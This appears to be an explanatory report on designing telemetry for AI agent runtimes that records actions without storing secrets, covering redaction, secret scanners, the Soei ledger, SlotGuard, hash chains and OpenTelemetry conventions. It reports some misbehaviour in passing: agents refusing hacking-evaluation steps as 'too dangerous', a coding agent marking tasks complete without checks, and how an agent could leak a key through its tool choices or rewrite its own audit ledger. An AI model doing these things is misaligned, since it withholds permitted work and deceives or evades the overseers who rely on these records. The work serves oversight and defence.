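# Recording what AI agents do without recording secrets: coarse, bounded telemetry for agent runtimes

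## What an agent runtime can record, and where secrets enter

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and chooses which tool to use next. The model only produces text, so separate software, the agent runtime, runs the model in a loop, gives it the tools and executes the calls it requests. Telemetry is the data a running system emits about its own behaviour. Developers, security teams and evaluators depend on it because they can learn little about the commands an agent ran from its final answer.

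An agent runtime handles two kinds of information, content and metadata. Content includes the prompts, the model's replies and reasoning text, and the arguments and results of its tool calls. Metadata is the other facts about an event, such as the tool's name, the time, the duration, the output size and the outcome. Secrets are values, such as passwords, API keys and session tokens, that grant access to anyone who holds them. They appear in the content, so a runtime that records everything copies them into another data store.

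### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's machine. The runtime assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the working directory, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. The request contains the tool's name, an identifier, and the arguments as a text string. For the shell tool, the arguments include the command and the directory to run it in. The runtime runs the command, labels the output with the same identifier, appends the request and output to the prompt, and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

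Codex sends the whole history with every request, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before, including any secrets in it. If a turn takes *n* requests, with one tool call after each but the last, the output of call *k* appears in *n − k* of them. In a turn of 40 requests, a password that the third call returns goes to the model 37 times, and a runtime that logs every request in full stores 37 copies. The user's next message starts from the same history. Once the history passes a size threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, which may or may not remove the password.

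### Metrics, traces and logs

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats and libraries for telemetry. Its *Observability primer* distinguishes metrics, logs and traces. A metric, such as an error rate, aggregates numbers over a period. A log is a timestamped message that need not belong to any particular request. A trace follows one request through a system and consists of spans. Each span records one timed operation and its attributes, which are named fields such as `http.response.status_code` with the value 200. Spans nest to show which operation caused which, and the root span covers the whole request.

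The agent loop fits this scheme easily. The root span covers the task, from the user's request to the final message, and every model call and tool call gets a span beneath it. At each step the runtime has both metadata and content in hand. (Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes.)

| Step | Metadata | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | number of items, length in tokens | instructions, the user's request, all earlier tool results |
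| Model call | model name, tokens in and out, duration, error code | reasoning text, reply |
| Tool call | tool name, start time, identifier | command, file path, database query |
| Tool result | duration, outcome, size | file text, command output, error message |
| Final message | number of calls, total duration | the answer |

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, observes that the two columns also differ in structure. The instrumentation code determines the span types, model identifiers and links between spans, whereas users' questions, retrieved text and model messages depend on the task. A developer can therefore list in advance every value a well-defined outcome field may take, but not every possible output of a shell command.

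### Actions, data exchanged and reasoning

The record can also be sorted by subject. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026), a Python logging framework, divides it into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers the agent's actions: which method ran, with what arguments, for how long and with what result. The contextual surface covers the data the agent exchanges with outside systems such as websites, databases and files. The cognitive surface covers the agent's reasoning, including prompts, completions, plans and reflections. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) adopts the same division for its own monitoring system.

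AgentTrace collects data from each surface differently. For actions, it wraps the agent's public methods. The wrapper writes a start event with a summary of the arguments, then either a complete event with the duration and a summary of the result, or an error event with the error text. For outside systems, it patches the standard libraries for web requests, databases and caches so they emit spans without further work by the developer. For reasoning, it searches the model's output for marked segments, stores them as separate events and passes on the cleaned answer. Every event includes an identifier, the surface, the trace and span it belongs to, and a precise time.

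Secrets can enter on all three surfaces. A summary of a shell call's arguments may include a command with a password in it, and the error message from a failed database connection may repeat the full address. On the contextual surface, AgentTrace records the headers of web requests, where services commonly expect an access key. Codex's own requests to the model, for example, carry an authorization header. The cognitive surface stores raw prompts, which contain whatever the agent has read so far. AlSayyad and colleagues designed the schema for security analysis, but they do not specify what a "summary" leaves out or describe any step that removes secrets.

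Agents are likely to encounter secrets often, judging by how people currently equip them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for binding agents' credentials to hardware, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these servers, 88% require credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or personal tokens. It also cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them still valid. These figures describe files, not telemetry, but coding agents ordinarily open configuration files, and *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) reports credential-like strings in the raw records of 16 out of 45 coding sessions. Developers also log secrets by accident. The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* warns against logging whole compound objects, because a secret may be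 in a part that nobody thought about.

### A database password at four levels of detail

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a web shop whose newest release does not start. (All names and values here are invented.) The model requests the configuration file, and the runtime returns its text, which includes a database address with the user name `deploy` and the password `tulip-9047-harbor`. From then on, the password is part of the prompt. The model next requests a shell command that lists the structural changes ("migrations") that earlier releases made to the database. The database client needs the password, so the model writes it into the command. The output shows that one migration is missing. The agent applies it, and the shop starts.

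A runtime could record the shell call that lists the migrations in any of these ways:

| Level | What the store holds |
|---|---|
| Full text | `psql postgresql://deploy:tulip-9047-harbor@db.shop.internal/orders -c "select * from migrations"`, followed by the output |
| Redacted text | `psql postgresql://deploy:[PASSWORD]@db.shop.internal/orders -c "select * from migrations"`, followed by the output |
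| Content-free event | tool: shell; program: database client; outcome: success; duration: 1–5 s; output: 1–10 kB; time; links to the task and to the preceding call |
| Daily count | shell calls by all agents that day: 412, of which 9 failed |

With the full text, an overseer can tell which database the agent opened, what it asked for, whether it changed anything, and whether the same password later appeared in a message to an outside address. Everyone else who can read the store can learn the same things, and can also use the password to log in to the database. The Home Office describes these people as having access to log storage or log aggregation platforms but no right to the information itself. It also says that tokens and application secrets allow their holder to impersonate users and gain privileges. In the example, a support engineer, or an intruder who has taken over the engineer's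 account, can open the shop's order database until somebody changes the password.

Redaction, which means finding sensitive strings in text and removing or replacing them, takes away very little that the overseer needs. The query is still legible. The overseer can no longer tell whether two commands used the same password, but numbered placeholders would restore even that. The difficulty is in finding the secrets. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that scans its files for secrets with a set of pattern rules, then scans the redacted output again. The scanner's documented blind spots include passwords and connection strings, and the secret in the example is a password. Unless the operator adds a masking step that covers it, the "redacted" record could be identical to the full text, and more dangerous because its readers believe it to be clean. OpenTelemetry's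 *Handling sensitive data* explains that the software cannot determine by itself which data is sensitive in a given setting. Nothing in the form of `tulip-9047-harbor`, for example, marks it as a password rather than the name of a server. Even a redaction that catches every password leaves any customer details in the output, along with host names and table names that are useful to someone planning an intrusion.

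The content-free event follows a pattern recommended in older security guidance. MITRE's *MID-084*, an entry in a catalogue of defences for embedded devices, suggests that a device log the fact that a user tried to sign in from a given address, but not the password they used. Applied to the agent, this lets an overseer see that it ran a database client right after it read a file, that the call succeeded, and that it was not one of twenty retries. But a command that deleted every order could leave the same event. The designer might add a field that separates reading from writing, but the runtime would then have to classify each command correctly before discarding its text, and the designer would have to foresee that somebody will need the distinction. Nobody can use such an event to log in, but it can be used in other ways its designer may not want. For example, a manager could reconstruct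 the developer's working hours from the times.

An overseer can tell from the daily count whether shell use or failures have doubled since last week, which may be enough to start an inquiry. But the count contains no details that would help an inquiry into this particular repair. A company-wide total of 412 calls is also of little use to an intruder or a nosy colleague, as long as nobody breaks it down into smaller counts.

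### Coarse and bounded

A coarse record keeps categories, counts and ranges instead of exact values or text. A bounded field has a preset limit on its possible values, its length or the number of its records. The two properties protect against different things, though they often occur together, as in a count of calls by outcome.

A field with a length limit can still contain a secret. According to Observe, a vendor of monitoring software, OpenTelemetry by default allows at most 128 attributes per record and sets no limit on the length of a value. Microsoft's documentation of a comparable setting gives an example limit of 4,096 characters per value, intended to save memory. In the example database address, the first 20 characters are the protocol and user name and the next 17 are the password, so even a field cut off at 40 characters would contain the whole password.

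A closed list of values limits a field much more strongly than a maximum length does. A field with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information, so one that allows only success, error and timeout carries at most about 1.6 bits. By contrast, 22 characters of text in the usual 64-character encoding are enough to hold a 128-bit key. Information also adds up across records. An agent that chooses freely among eight tools can convey three bits with each choice, so a sequence of 43 tool names could in principle encode a 128-bit key. The agent would have to do this deliberately, but the possibility shows why limiting each field separately does not bound the record as a whole.

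Conversely, a coarse count can identify one person. Suppose the company splits its daily total by team, tool and hour, and the table shows one call to the payroll database between 2 and 3 a.m. from a team of one. Every colleague would know whose call it was, even though the record contains no text and no exact time.

OpenTelemetry's *Metrics* defines cardinality as the number of unique combinations of attributes that a metric reports. Each added attribute can multiply this number. Twenty tools, three outcomes and six ranges of duration give 360 combinations, and adding an identifier for each of 500 users raises the total to 180,000, each describing a single person. OpenTelemetry names user identifiers as a typical cause of trouble, by which it means memory use. By default, its library tracks 2,000 combinations per metric and merges the rest into a single overflow entry without the original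 attributes. This cap doesn't protect privacy, since each combination it keeps may well identify a different user.

The cap can also hurt oversight. In OpenTelemetry's example, a counter records the path of each web request and whether the request succeeded. After the overflow, the counter still counts a failed request on a new path, but drops both the path and the fact that the request failed. The overall total stays correct, but an alert that counts failures can stop firing. A runtime that labels its metrics with file paths risks the same problem, because an agent doing ordinary work in a large code base will use up 2,000 combinations.

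### Two demands on the same record

Overseers want detail because they cannot list all their questions beforehand. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart, the evaluation organisation METR and others, gives an example. The researchers ran agents ten times through each of 40 hacking exercises, and the scores were unexpectedly low. The scores alone would have been consistent with a lack of skill. But when the researchers read a sample of low-scoring transcripts, they found several in which the agent had declined to take key steps, often saying they were "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" caught a few refusals but missed others, because different models word their refusals differently. No metadata field that anyone would have thought to define in advance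 could have explained the low scores. Wang and colleagues point out that later analysis can only infer what the original log omits. They also caution that even detailed logs may not provide sufficient evidence. For instance, fewer of the logging systems they reviewed record permissions than record inputs and outputs, so an overseer may have the exact command but no record of whether the agent was allowed to run it.

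Data minimisation is a reason to record less. This rule, binding in many places under data-protection law, requires an organisation to limit personal data to what its stated purpose needs. For telemetry, OpenTelemetry advises collecting only what serves an observability purpose, avoiding personal information unless it is absolutely necessary, considering whether aggregated or anonymised data would do, and reviewing the collected attributes regularly. Keeping data in case somebody has a question later fits this rule poorly, because the rule starts from a stated purpose. A database password may not be personal data, but there is still reason to leave it out, because anyone who obtains a copy can use it to open the database.

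An overseer reviewing the repaired deployment rarely needs the password `tulip-9047-harbor`, but does need the text around it, which shows whether the agent listed the migrations or deleted the orders. A runtime that cannot reliably recognise the password can keep it out of the store only by dropping the whole string that contains it, including the evidence of what the agent did.

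## Secrets in 45 coding-agent sessions, and a ledger that stores no content

Khan and K S, who work at Intel, built Soei, a recorder that drops the whole string. It reads the transcripts that a coding agent leaves on a developer's machine, discards nearly all the text, and writes the remaining facts to an append-only ledger. They ran Soei on more than five months of one developer's real work, which let them count the secrets in the raw transcripts and test which questions about the agent's work the ledger could still answer.

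### Secrets in the raw transcripts

The corpus consists of every transcript from the Copilot agent in the VS Code editor on the first author's workstation. It covers 45 sessions between 23 April and 5 October 2026, with 102,233 records and 20,577 tool calls. The work ranged from validation scripts for manufactured chips to web portals and documentation.

Khan and K S searched the records for the token formats of GitHub, AWS and Slack, for the header lines of private keys, and for text that assigns a value to a password. They found matches in 1,326 records, about 1.3% of the total, from 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of these records are human prompts. The agent wrote the other 97%, made up of 654 messages and 628 tool-call arguments. It repeated secrets in its replies and copied them into commands, so a filter on what the developer typed would have missed nearly all of the records with matches.

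The search found 208 high-confidence matches to known token formats. They come from only five different tokens, in 11 sessions, so each token appears about 42 times on average.

The total of 1,326 could be too low or too high. The three categories account for all of the matches, so none were counted in tool results, although files that the agent reads are an obvious source of passwords. Soei's adapter takes only an identifier and a success flag from a finished call, so the count may never have covered the output. The total could also include false matches, because a pattern for password assignments can match placeholders and test values, and the study reports no manual check.

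### The privacy gate

Soei passes each event through three steps before it writes anything to the ledger.

Soei starts with an allowlist of the fields it may store for each type of event. By default, the list excludes prompts, messages, reasoning text, command bodies and tool output. For a file edit, the paper's sample event keeps the time, the session, the call's identifier and outcome, the file's hashed path, a flag that marks the file as code, and the position of the original record in the transcript. The event also names the fields that Soei dropped, so a reader can tell that there was a message but can't read it.

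Next, the gate scans the remaining strings for credential patterns and replaces each match with a labelled placeholder. This step is for secrets that appear in permitted fields.

Finally, the gate replaces file paths with salted hashes. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and there is no practical way to calculate the input from the string. The salt is an extra value hashed along with the path. It makes the path harder to find by hashing likely candidates, though such guessing can sometimes succeed. A table outside the ledger, on the developer's own machine, translates the hashes back into paths.

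For the invented web-shop repair, the ledger would hold a record much like the content-free event, with neither the database password nor the query.

The gate comes before the ledger because removing a secret afterwards is unreliable. By the time someone notices a password in a log, the log may have reached a backup, a search index and a colleague's screen recording, and deleting the original entry doesn't remove those copies. In a hash-chained ledger like Soei's, deleting an entry also makes the remaining entries fail verification.

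However, the gate protects only the new copy. Copilot's own transcripts stay on the workstation with all 1,326 records, and the sample event includes a pointer to its source there. Khan and K S write that the affected credentials must be replaced before anyone uses the corpus more widely.

### Allowlists and secret scanners

Forgetting to include a field in an allowlist leaves a fact out of the ledger, whereas forgetting to include a credential format in a scanner lets a secret in.

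A scanner's recall is the share of real secrets that it finds, and its precision is the share of its reports that are real secrets. In a telemetry store, a miss leaves a working credential in the record, while a false report removes a harmless string that an overseer may have needed.

*SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) reports the newest measurement, a test of ten systems on 198 values from the JavaScript code that 56 web applications send to browsers. Gorijala's own tool had the best combined score for precision and recall but still missed about 40 of the values. All the data come from a single client engagement, and 40 of the 198 values are identifiers that are not secrets by themselves. An AI model proposed most of the values and an analyst added others, so the benchmark omits any secret that both overlooked, and the true recall may be lower.

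TruffleHog, a widely used scanner, did much worse on similar web content, finding 71 of 194 credentials (36.6%) in the companion study *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026). Yet *IssueGuard* (2026), which tests scanners on GitHub issue reports, gives TruffleHog a recall of almost 94%. About half of what TruffleHog and its competitor Gitleaks flagged in those reports was harmless.

| Scanner | Text | Precision | Recall |
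|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | JavaScript from web applications | 86.8% | 79.8% |
| TruffleHog | GitHub issue reports | 55.39% | 93.94% |
| Gitleaks | GitHub issue reports | 49.10% | 90.20% |
| IssueGuard | GitHub issue reports | 92.49% | 92.91% |

This variation arises partly because a scanner's rule matches a credential together with the characters around it. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated credentials from 24 rules of one open-source scanner and placed them in twelve kinds of context, such as a quoted assignment, a configuration file and a web address. In eleven of the contexts, the right rule fired at least 99.76% of the time. When the credential ended in a hyphen, the rate fell to 52.33%. Five rules required a "word boundary" after the credential, and pattern matching doesn't count the position between a hyphen and a closing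 quotation mark as one. One in 64 keys for the e-mail service SendGrid ends in a hyphen, and the scanner missed every such key without warning.

Gitleaks has a different fault. For six of the nine credential types it detected in Mishra's tests, it accepts a credential only if a character from a fixed list follows it. Neighbouring characters did not affect TruffleHog's detection, but it covered the fewest types. Mishra, who wrote the first of the three scanners, declines to rank them because none of the differences in recall across the ten credential types they share is statistically significant.

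A rule that misses a token in one context will tend to miss it every time the agent writes it that way. With five tokens and about 42 copies of each, a scanner that overlooked a single token could leave dozens of copies in the store, any one of which would be enough for an intruder.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) examines conversations between users and AI models about code, which are the closest text to an agent transcript among these measurements. Patterns for API keys flagged 1,380 conversations. A classifier then removed those in which the "key" looked like a placeholder, leaving 209, and manual inspection confirmed real keys in 111. That is about one in twelve of the flagged conversations, which is a reason for caution about Soei's unchecked 1,326. Recall can't be calculated from this study because the researchers looked for keys only where the patterns had matched.

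Scanners are also easy to test badly. Seyedkazemi Ardebili had calculated perfect recall for the NovaFabric recorder before discovering that the scenarios behind the figure contained no secrets. In the one scenario that did contain a planted token, the scanner missed it in all ten runs because the token matched no format in its rules. Seyedkazemi Ardebili withdrew the figure and rebuilt the test. With repaired rules, the scanner removed all 14 types of planted credential and left nine harmless lookalikes intact. The old rules had destroyed three of those lookalikes on every run.

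Commercial products have the same weaknesses. According to Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction*, a documentation page for its AI agent monitoring service, secret redaction is off until a developer enables it, uses patterns taken from Gitleaks, and leaves user messages unchanged by default. The software looks for assignments such as `PASSWORD=` in tool arguments, tool results and system prompts, but not in the model's own text. If an agent wrote "I logged in with tulip-9047-harbor" in a reply, none of the listed patterns would match. The page is inconsistent about whether replies are scanned at all. According to one passage, the software scans them with its high-confidence patterns, but according to another, it does not scan generated text. In the Soei corpus, the agent's messages contained more matches than any other category.

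For the fields that it drops, Soei's allowlist avoids all of these errors, at the price of dropping the harmless text as well.

### SlotGuard, a gate before the model provider

An allowlist can only drop text that nobody needs any more, but a model cannot repair a configuration file without reading it. A developer who wants to keep secrets from the company that runs the model must therefore find the secrets in the text and replace them.

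*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a gate of this kind. It sits in the runtime on the user's machine and processes prompts and tool results before they go to the provider. In the paper's motivating example, taken from an audit of agent session logs, a debugging command had listed the running processes, and one process's command line contained an access key as a fallback value inside a shell expression. A scanner that looks only for plain assignments would have missed the key.

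SlotGuard replaces each secret it detects with an invented value of the same format, so commands and web addresses remain well formed. In file paths, it hides the private parts and keeps the parts the model can use, such as the folder's role and the file extension. The runtime keeps the real values in an internal table. When the model requests a tool call that contains an invented value, the runtime puts the real one back just before execution. SlotGuard also keeps a graph of related strings to recognise secrets whose parts appear in different places.

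Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 synthetic sessions. When they replaced secrets with labelled placeholders, 23.5% of the credentials still leaked, but none leaked with the full version of SlotGuard. The leaked credentials were the 200 that they had split into parts, so the whole difference comes from one type of exposure, which the graph is designed to catch.

The choice of replacement also greatly affected how often the agent succeeded. On 200 test tasks, four models succeeded 93.5–100% of the time with the original text and 89.5–100% with SlotGuard, but only 20.5–38.5% with labelled placeholders. Opaque redaction brought every model down to 2.5%. A placeholder can lead a model to treat a credential as missing, or it can break the syntax of a command that contains it.

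These results come from synthetic and replayed tasks. Xia and Park did not compare SlotGuard with production scanners or try to recover hidden values as an attacker would. They do not claim that it detects every secret. In a small test on filenames that were sensitive because of their meaning, the rules found 40%. An optional local model raised this to 100%, but took about three quarters of a second per pass, compared with microseconds for the rules.

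SlotGuard does not automatically keep secrets out of the operator's log either. The text sent to the provider contains the invented values, but the commands that the runtime executes contain the real ones, so a recorder that captures commands at execution would store the secrets.

### Hash chains

An overseer who has only the ledger cannot compare an entry with the command it describes, so it matters more that nobody has altered the entry. Soei protects its entries with a hash chain, a technique that Seyedkazemi Ardebili traces to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. If *eᵢ* is the *i*-th event and ‖ means joining two strings, the hash stored with each event is

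*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ canonical(*eᵢ*))

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. "Canonical" means that Soei writes the event in one fixed format, so any program produces the same string from the same event. Each hash depends on the previous one and therefore on all earlier events.

Real hashes are too long to check by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds a number for the event, and keeps the last three digits. The number is 11 for a successful edit, 10 for a failed edit and 21 for a successful test run, and the starting hash is 0.

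| Entry | Original event | Original hash | Forged event | Forged hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | successful edit (11) | 37 × 0 + 11 = 11 | successful edit (11) | 11 |
| 2 | failed edit (10) | 37 × 11 + 10 = 417 | successful edit (11) | 37 × 11 + 11 = 418 |
| 3 | successful test (21) | 37 × 417 + 21 = 15,450 → 450 | successful test (21) | 37 × 418 + 21 = 15,487 → 487 |

Suppose someone hides the failed edit by changing entry 2 from 10 to 11. A verifier recalculates the hash as 418, finds 417 in the ledger and reports a mismatch. If the forger also changes that hash to 418, the verifier gets 487 for entry 3 but finds 450. Once the forger changes this hash too, the ledger matches the right-hand columns and every hash in it is correct. The verifier can then detect the forgery only if the original final hash, 450, was kept somewhere the forger cannot reach. SHA-256 offers no more protection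 against a full rewrite, because anyone can calculate it. But with SHA-256, unlike the toy function, nobody knows a practical way to adjust entry 3 so that the chain still ends in the original final hash.

Cutting entries off the end is even easier, because the first two entries alone form a valid ledger that ends in 417. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens genome designs produced by AI agents, therefore lets a verifier check the log against a latest hash and an entry count from an independent source, although its current release does not operate an outside store for them. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which controls what agents are allowed to do, suggests keeping the latest hash in storage that blocks overwriting or in a public append-only log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders must still trust the operator if the operator controls the log.

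Soei's tamper test covered only a partial edit. Khan and K S changed one outcome in the middle of the ledger, and verification failed as it should. Soei also records the latest hash in a manifest, but the prototype runs on a single machine, and the paper lists signed statements that outsiders could check as a future improvement. Writing the full ledger of 42,398 events took less than half a second, so a forger with write access could recalculate the whole chain almost instantly. An agent that runs shell commands under the developer's account might have that access.

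A chain also cannot show an event that was never recorded in it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another chained recorder, excludes completeness from its goals. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that an early build of NovaFabric had recorded no network calls, file events or human approvals in any real run, and had reported no error. A seal on such a record would prove only that nobody had changed it after it was sealed. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommend comparing the agent's log with a record the agent does not write. For example, an auditor could compare it with the mail server's delivery log to check a claim that it contains every external e-mail.

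In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of the content instead of the content itself, so an operator can erase old content and still verify the chain. The hash remains, however, and someone may be able to guess short or predictable content from it.

### What the ledger can answer without text

Failed edits are the simplest case. Soei records a file change as proposed when the agent requests it, and as acknowledged only when the result shows that the edit succeeded. Of 3,548 edit requests, 40 (1.1%) never succeeded. These were spread over 30 episodes, where an episode runs from one human prompt to the next. A monitor that logged only the requests would have shown all 40 as done. Adding one outcome field with a few permitted values prevents this error.

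The study's main question was how often the agent changed code and then handed control back without checking the result. An episode counts as unverified if no check follows the last successful code edit. Tests and builds count as checks, and so does running the edited script or opening the page in a browser. The classifier labelled 224 of 893 code-editing episodes as unverified, or 25.1%. The first author then inspected random samples of 30 episodes for each label and judged 25 of the "unverified" labels and 29 of the "verified" labels to be correct. Correcting for both kinds of error gives

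0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234

or 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. The agent's own to-do lists were less reliable still. Of 322 items that it marked as completed after an edit, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark. Neither figure measures whether the code was correct, and the prototype counts a failed test as a check.

This result depends on content more than the ledger's format suggests. Usually only the text of a terminal command shows whether it is a test, and the allowlist drops that text. The sample event for a check contains the label "test" and no command, so the software must assign the label before it discards the command. The first version of the classifier put the unverified share at 42.1%, because it overlooked builds, import checks and test scripts with unusual names. The first author found these mistakes by reading tool names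 and shortened commands, and Khan and K S then reclassified the whole corpus with the improved rules. With only the ledger, they could not have corrected the figure. One of their design principles is to store evidence before interpreting it, so that they can apply better rules later, but the allowlist makes this impossible for commands.

### What limits on history cost

Khan and K S also measured what an overseer loses when a tool limits how much history it considers. A 24-hour limit would cut off part of 19 of the 45 sessions. A 2 MiB limit on how much of a transcript the tool reloads after a restart affects only the six largest transcripts. The paper's summary gives 48.1% as the share of all bytes that lay beyond this limit, but its results section gives 48.1% as the share in those six transcripts, including the parts within the limit. In that case, the share beyond the limit would be a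 little under a third.

A time limit can hide connections between sessions. One simple rule links two sessions if the second starts within ten minutes of the end of the first. It flagged seven pairs, six of them correctly. Comparing path hashes revealed 24 pairs in which one session read a file that another had last written, so the rule had found only a quarter of them. The median gap between writing and reading was 8.8 days. The 24 pairs are an imperfect standard, because something outside the recorded sessions could have overwritten a file between the write and the read.

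Path hashes can link sessions only if the same path gives the same hash in each session. SlotGuard instead uses a new key for every session, so nobody can match its identifiers directly across sessions. An operator has to choose for each field whether its identifiers should stay the same across sessions, since an identifier that lets an overseer follow a file for months lets everyone else with access to the store do the same.

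Dropping the text also reduces the need to limit history. The ledger takes up 15.2 MB, compared with 76.1 MB for the raw transcripts, so a developer can easily keep all five months. A coarse record of the entire period is more useful for tracing files between sessions than the full text of the last day.

### Testing the claim of zero secrets

Khan and K S report that the ledger contains no content and no credential matches. This is good evidence that the allowlist worked on their corpus. Their search found 628 records with credential matches among the tool arguments, so if tool arguments had reached the ledger, it would probably have found matches there too.

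The zero result is weaker evidence for other parts of the gate. The search covers only a handful of formats, so it would miss a password in an ordinary sentence both before and after filtering. The result is also weak evidence that the pattern scan works, because the allowlist had already removed most of the text where the scan could have found anything. The paper's overview of the prototype lists the allowlist and the hashing as implemented, but describes the scan only as validated, based on the same zero result.

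The format of the events is a better reason to believe the claim. Outcomes, identifiers and hashes leave little room for a secret, and a reader can check the list of fields without relying on a search. Each new field would need to be checked too. For example, the researchers plan to add hashes of file contents, which would link sessions more accurately but would also put a fingerprint of every configuration file in the ledger.

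All the data come from one developer and one agent product, and the researchers present the work as a pilot. The rates may be very different in a team that keeps its passwords in a separate vault. The first author supplied the sessions, helped shape the classifier's rules and did the audits, and reports two misreadings, including a file transfer mistaken for a run of the changed script. These audits cover the unverified edits, and no comparable audit covers the secret counts. The researchers are withholding the corpus, partly because it contains secrets, so outsiders cannot repeat the count on the same data.

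Much of the architecture exists only as a specification, including the access-controlled interface, the export to OpenTelemetry and the adapters for agents other than Copilot. The gate has therefore processed only one transcript format, and vendors change their formats without notice. Soei's design marks unfamiliar formats as unknown, but it could still miss a change in what a familiar field contains. If a vendor began putting command text into a field on the allowlist, only the pattern scan could catch the secrets in it.

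## OpenTelemetry's conventions and the defaults of Claude Code and Codex

Soei depends on a transcript format that the vendor can change without notice. A runtime avoids this problem if it emits telemetry itself, using field names that other software already supports. OpenTelemetry provides most of what a runtime needs to do this. Programs use its protocol, OTLP, to send metrics, logs and traces to a collector, a service that can filter the data before passing them to a store. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions define the names and meanings of the fields, and one set covers generative AI.

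Both parts are necessary. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the vendor TrueFoundry, that two teams can send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means. The conventions also leave content out by default. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two coding agents that export OpenTelemetry data, follow that default to very different degrees.

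### How the conventions rank fields

OpenTelemetry's conventions give every field a requirement level. Software that follows them always records required fields, and records conditionally required fields when a stated condition holds. For example, it records an error type when the operation fails. It records recommended fields unless the user turns them off, and opt-in fields only if the user turns them on.

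The agent span in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and the corresponding span for a tool call have these main fields:

| Level | Agent span | Tool span |
|---|---|---|
| Required | operation, model provider | operation, tool name |
| Conditionally required | error type; the agent's name, identifier, version and description; conversation identifier; model requested | error type |
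| Recommended | tokens in and out, reason the model stopped, response identifier, settings such as temperature | call identifier, tool type, tool description |
| Opt-in | input messages, output messages, system instructions, tool definitions | arguments, result |

In OpenTelemetry's conventions, every field for conversation text, tool arguments or tool results is opt-in. By default, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the telemetry includes the model and its token counts but not the full text of prompts, replies, tool calls or tool results.

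OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the page on individual model calls, gives different reasons for different fields. It warns that input and output messages are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data, and says that tool definitions can be large.

The default fields can still hold free text. The application's developer writes the agent's description, and the conventions require it when it is available, so a customer's name in the description would appear on every span for that agent. The provider field has a list of 15 known values, but software may use others. The conventions keep out the fields most likely to contain secrets but don't restrict the values of the rest. An exporter can add these restrictions, as the exporter in the open-source agent OpenClaw does.

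### Where to put content

The specification gives developers three choices for content. They can leave it out, which is the default. They can record it on the spans, which suits test environments and stores that have room for the content and may lawfully hold it. Or they can upload it to separate storage and put only a reference on the span, which the specification recommends for production systems with sensitive or bulky content.

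For the web-shop repair, leaving content out gives a record like the content-free event, and putting it on the spans gives one like the full text. If the spans instead hold a reference to content in a separate store, an engineer investigating slow calls sees only the reference, and an investigator with access to that store can follow it to the command. The company can also delete the text after a week and keep the span for a year. But the password is still in the store, and its protection depends on the store's access controls.

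None of these choices removes secrets from the content. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow software to offer users a way to filter or truncate messages, but do not require it.

### A standard still in development

The conventions still have "Development" status, not a stable version, so field names may change. According to Wang, OpenTelemetry moved them into their own repository in June 2026, with version 1.42.0 of its main conventions, and the new repository had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page, confirms that the project no longer maintains the text there, so the last numbered release that contains the definitions is 1.41.

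OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions have changed often. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to them in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Before 1.37, each chat message was a separate event, which made long conversations hard to query. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, version 1.39 added MCP, and version 1.41 required tool span names to include the tool's name.

These changes can let secrets through a filter. OpenTelemetry tells existing libraries to keep emitting version 1.36 or older of the conventions until the user opts into the new format. A company could run one library that records messages as separate events and another that records them in `gen_ai.input.messages`. A collector rule that deletes only the new field would miss the messages in the old events. A similar problem can arise within Claude Code alone. Since version 2.1.287, it has recorded prompt text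 under two names, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, and Anthropic advises operators who filter by name to list both.

Claude Code also uses OpenTelemetry's protocol, but most of its field names are its own, and some fields differ in meaning from their counterparts in the conventions. If a request contains 2,000 new tokens and 40,000 that the provider had cached, Claude Code reports 2,000 input tokens, whereas the count under the conventions would be 42,000. A company that compares agents by token use has to correct for this difference first.

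### Claude Code with every content switch off

Claude Code sends no OpenTelemetry data until a developer or administrator turns on export and chooses a destination. With export on and all the content switches off, its log of the web-shop repair starts with an event recording the length of the developer's request. Each model call adds an event with the model's name, the duration, the token counts and the estimated cost. Each tool call adds a decision event recording whether the call was accepted or rejected and the source of that decision. If the tool runs, a result event records the tool's name, whether it succeeded, an error category, the duration in milliseconds, and the sizes of the input and result in bytes. A shared identifier links all these events to the request that triggered them.

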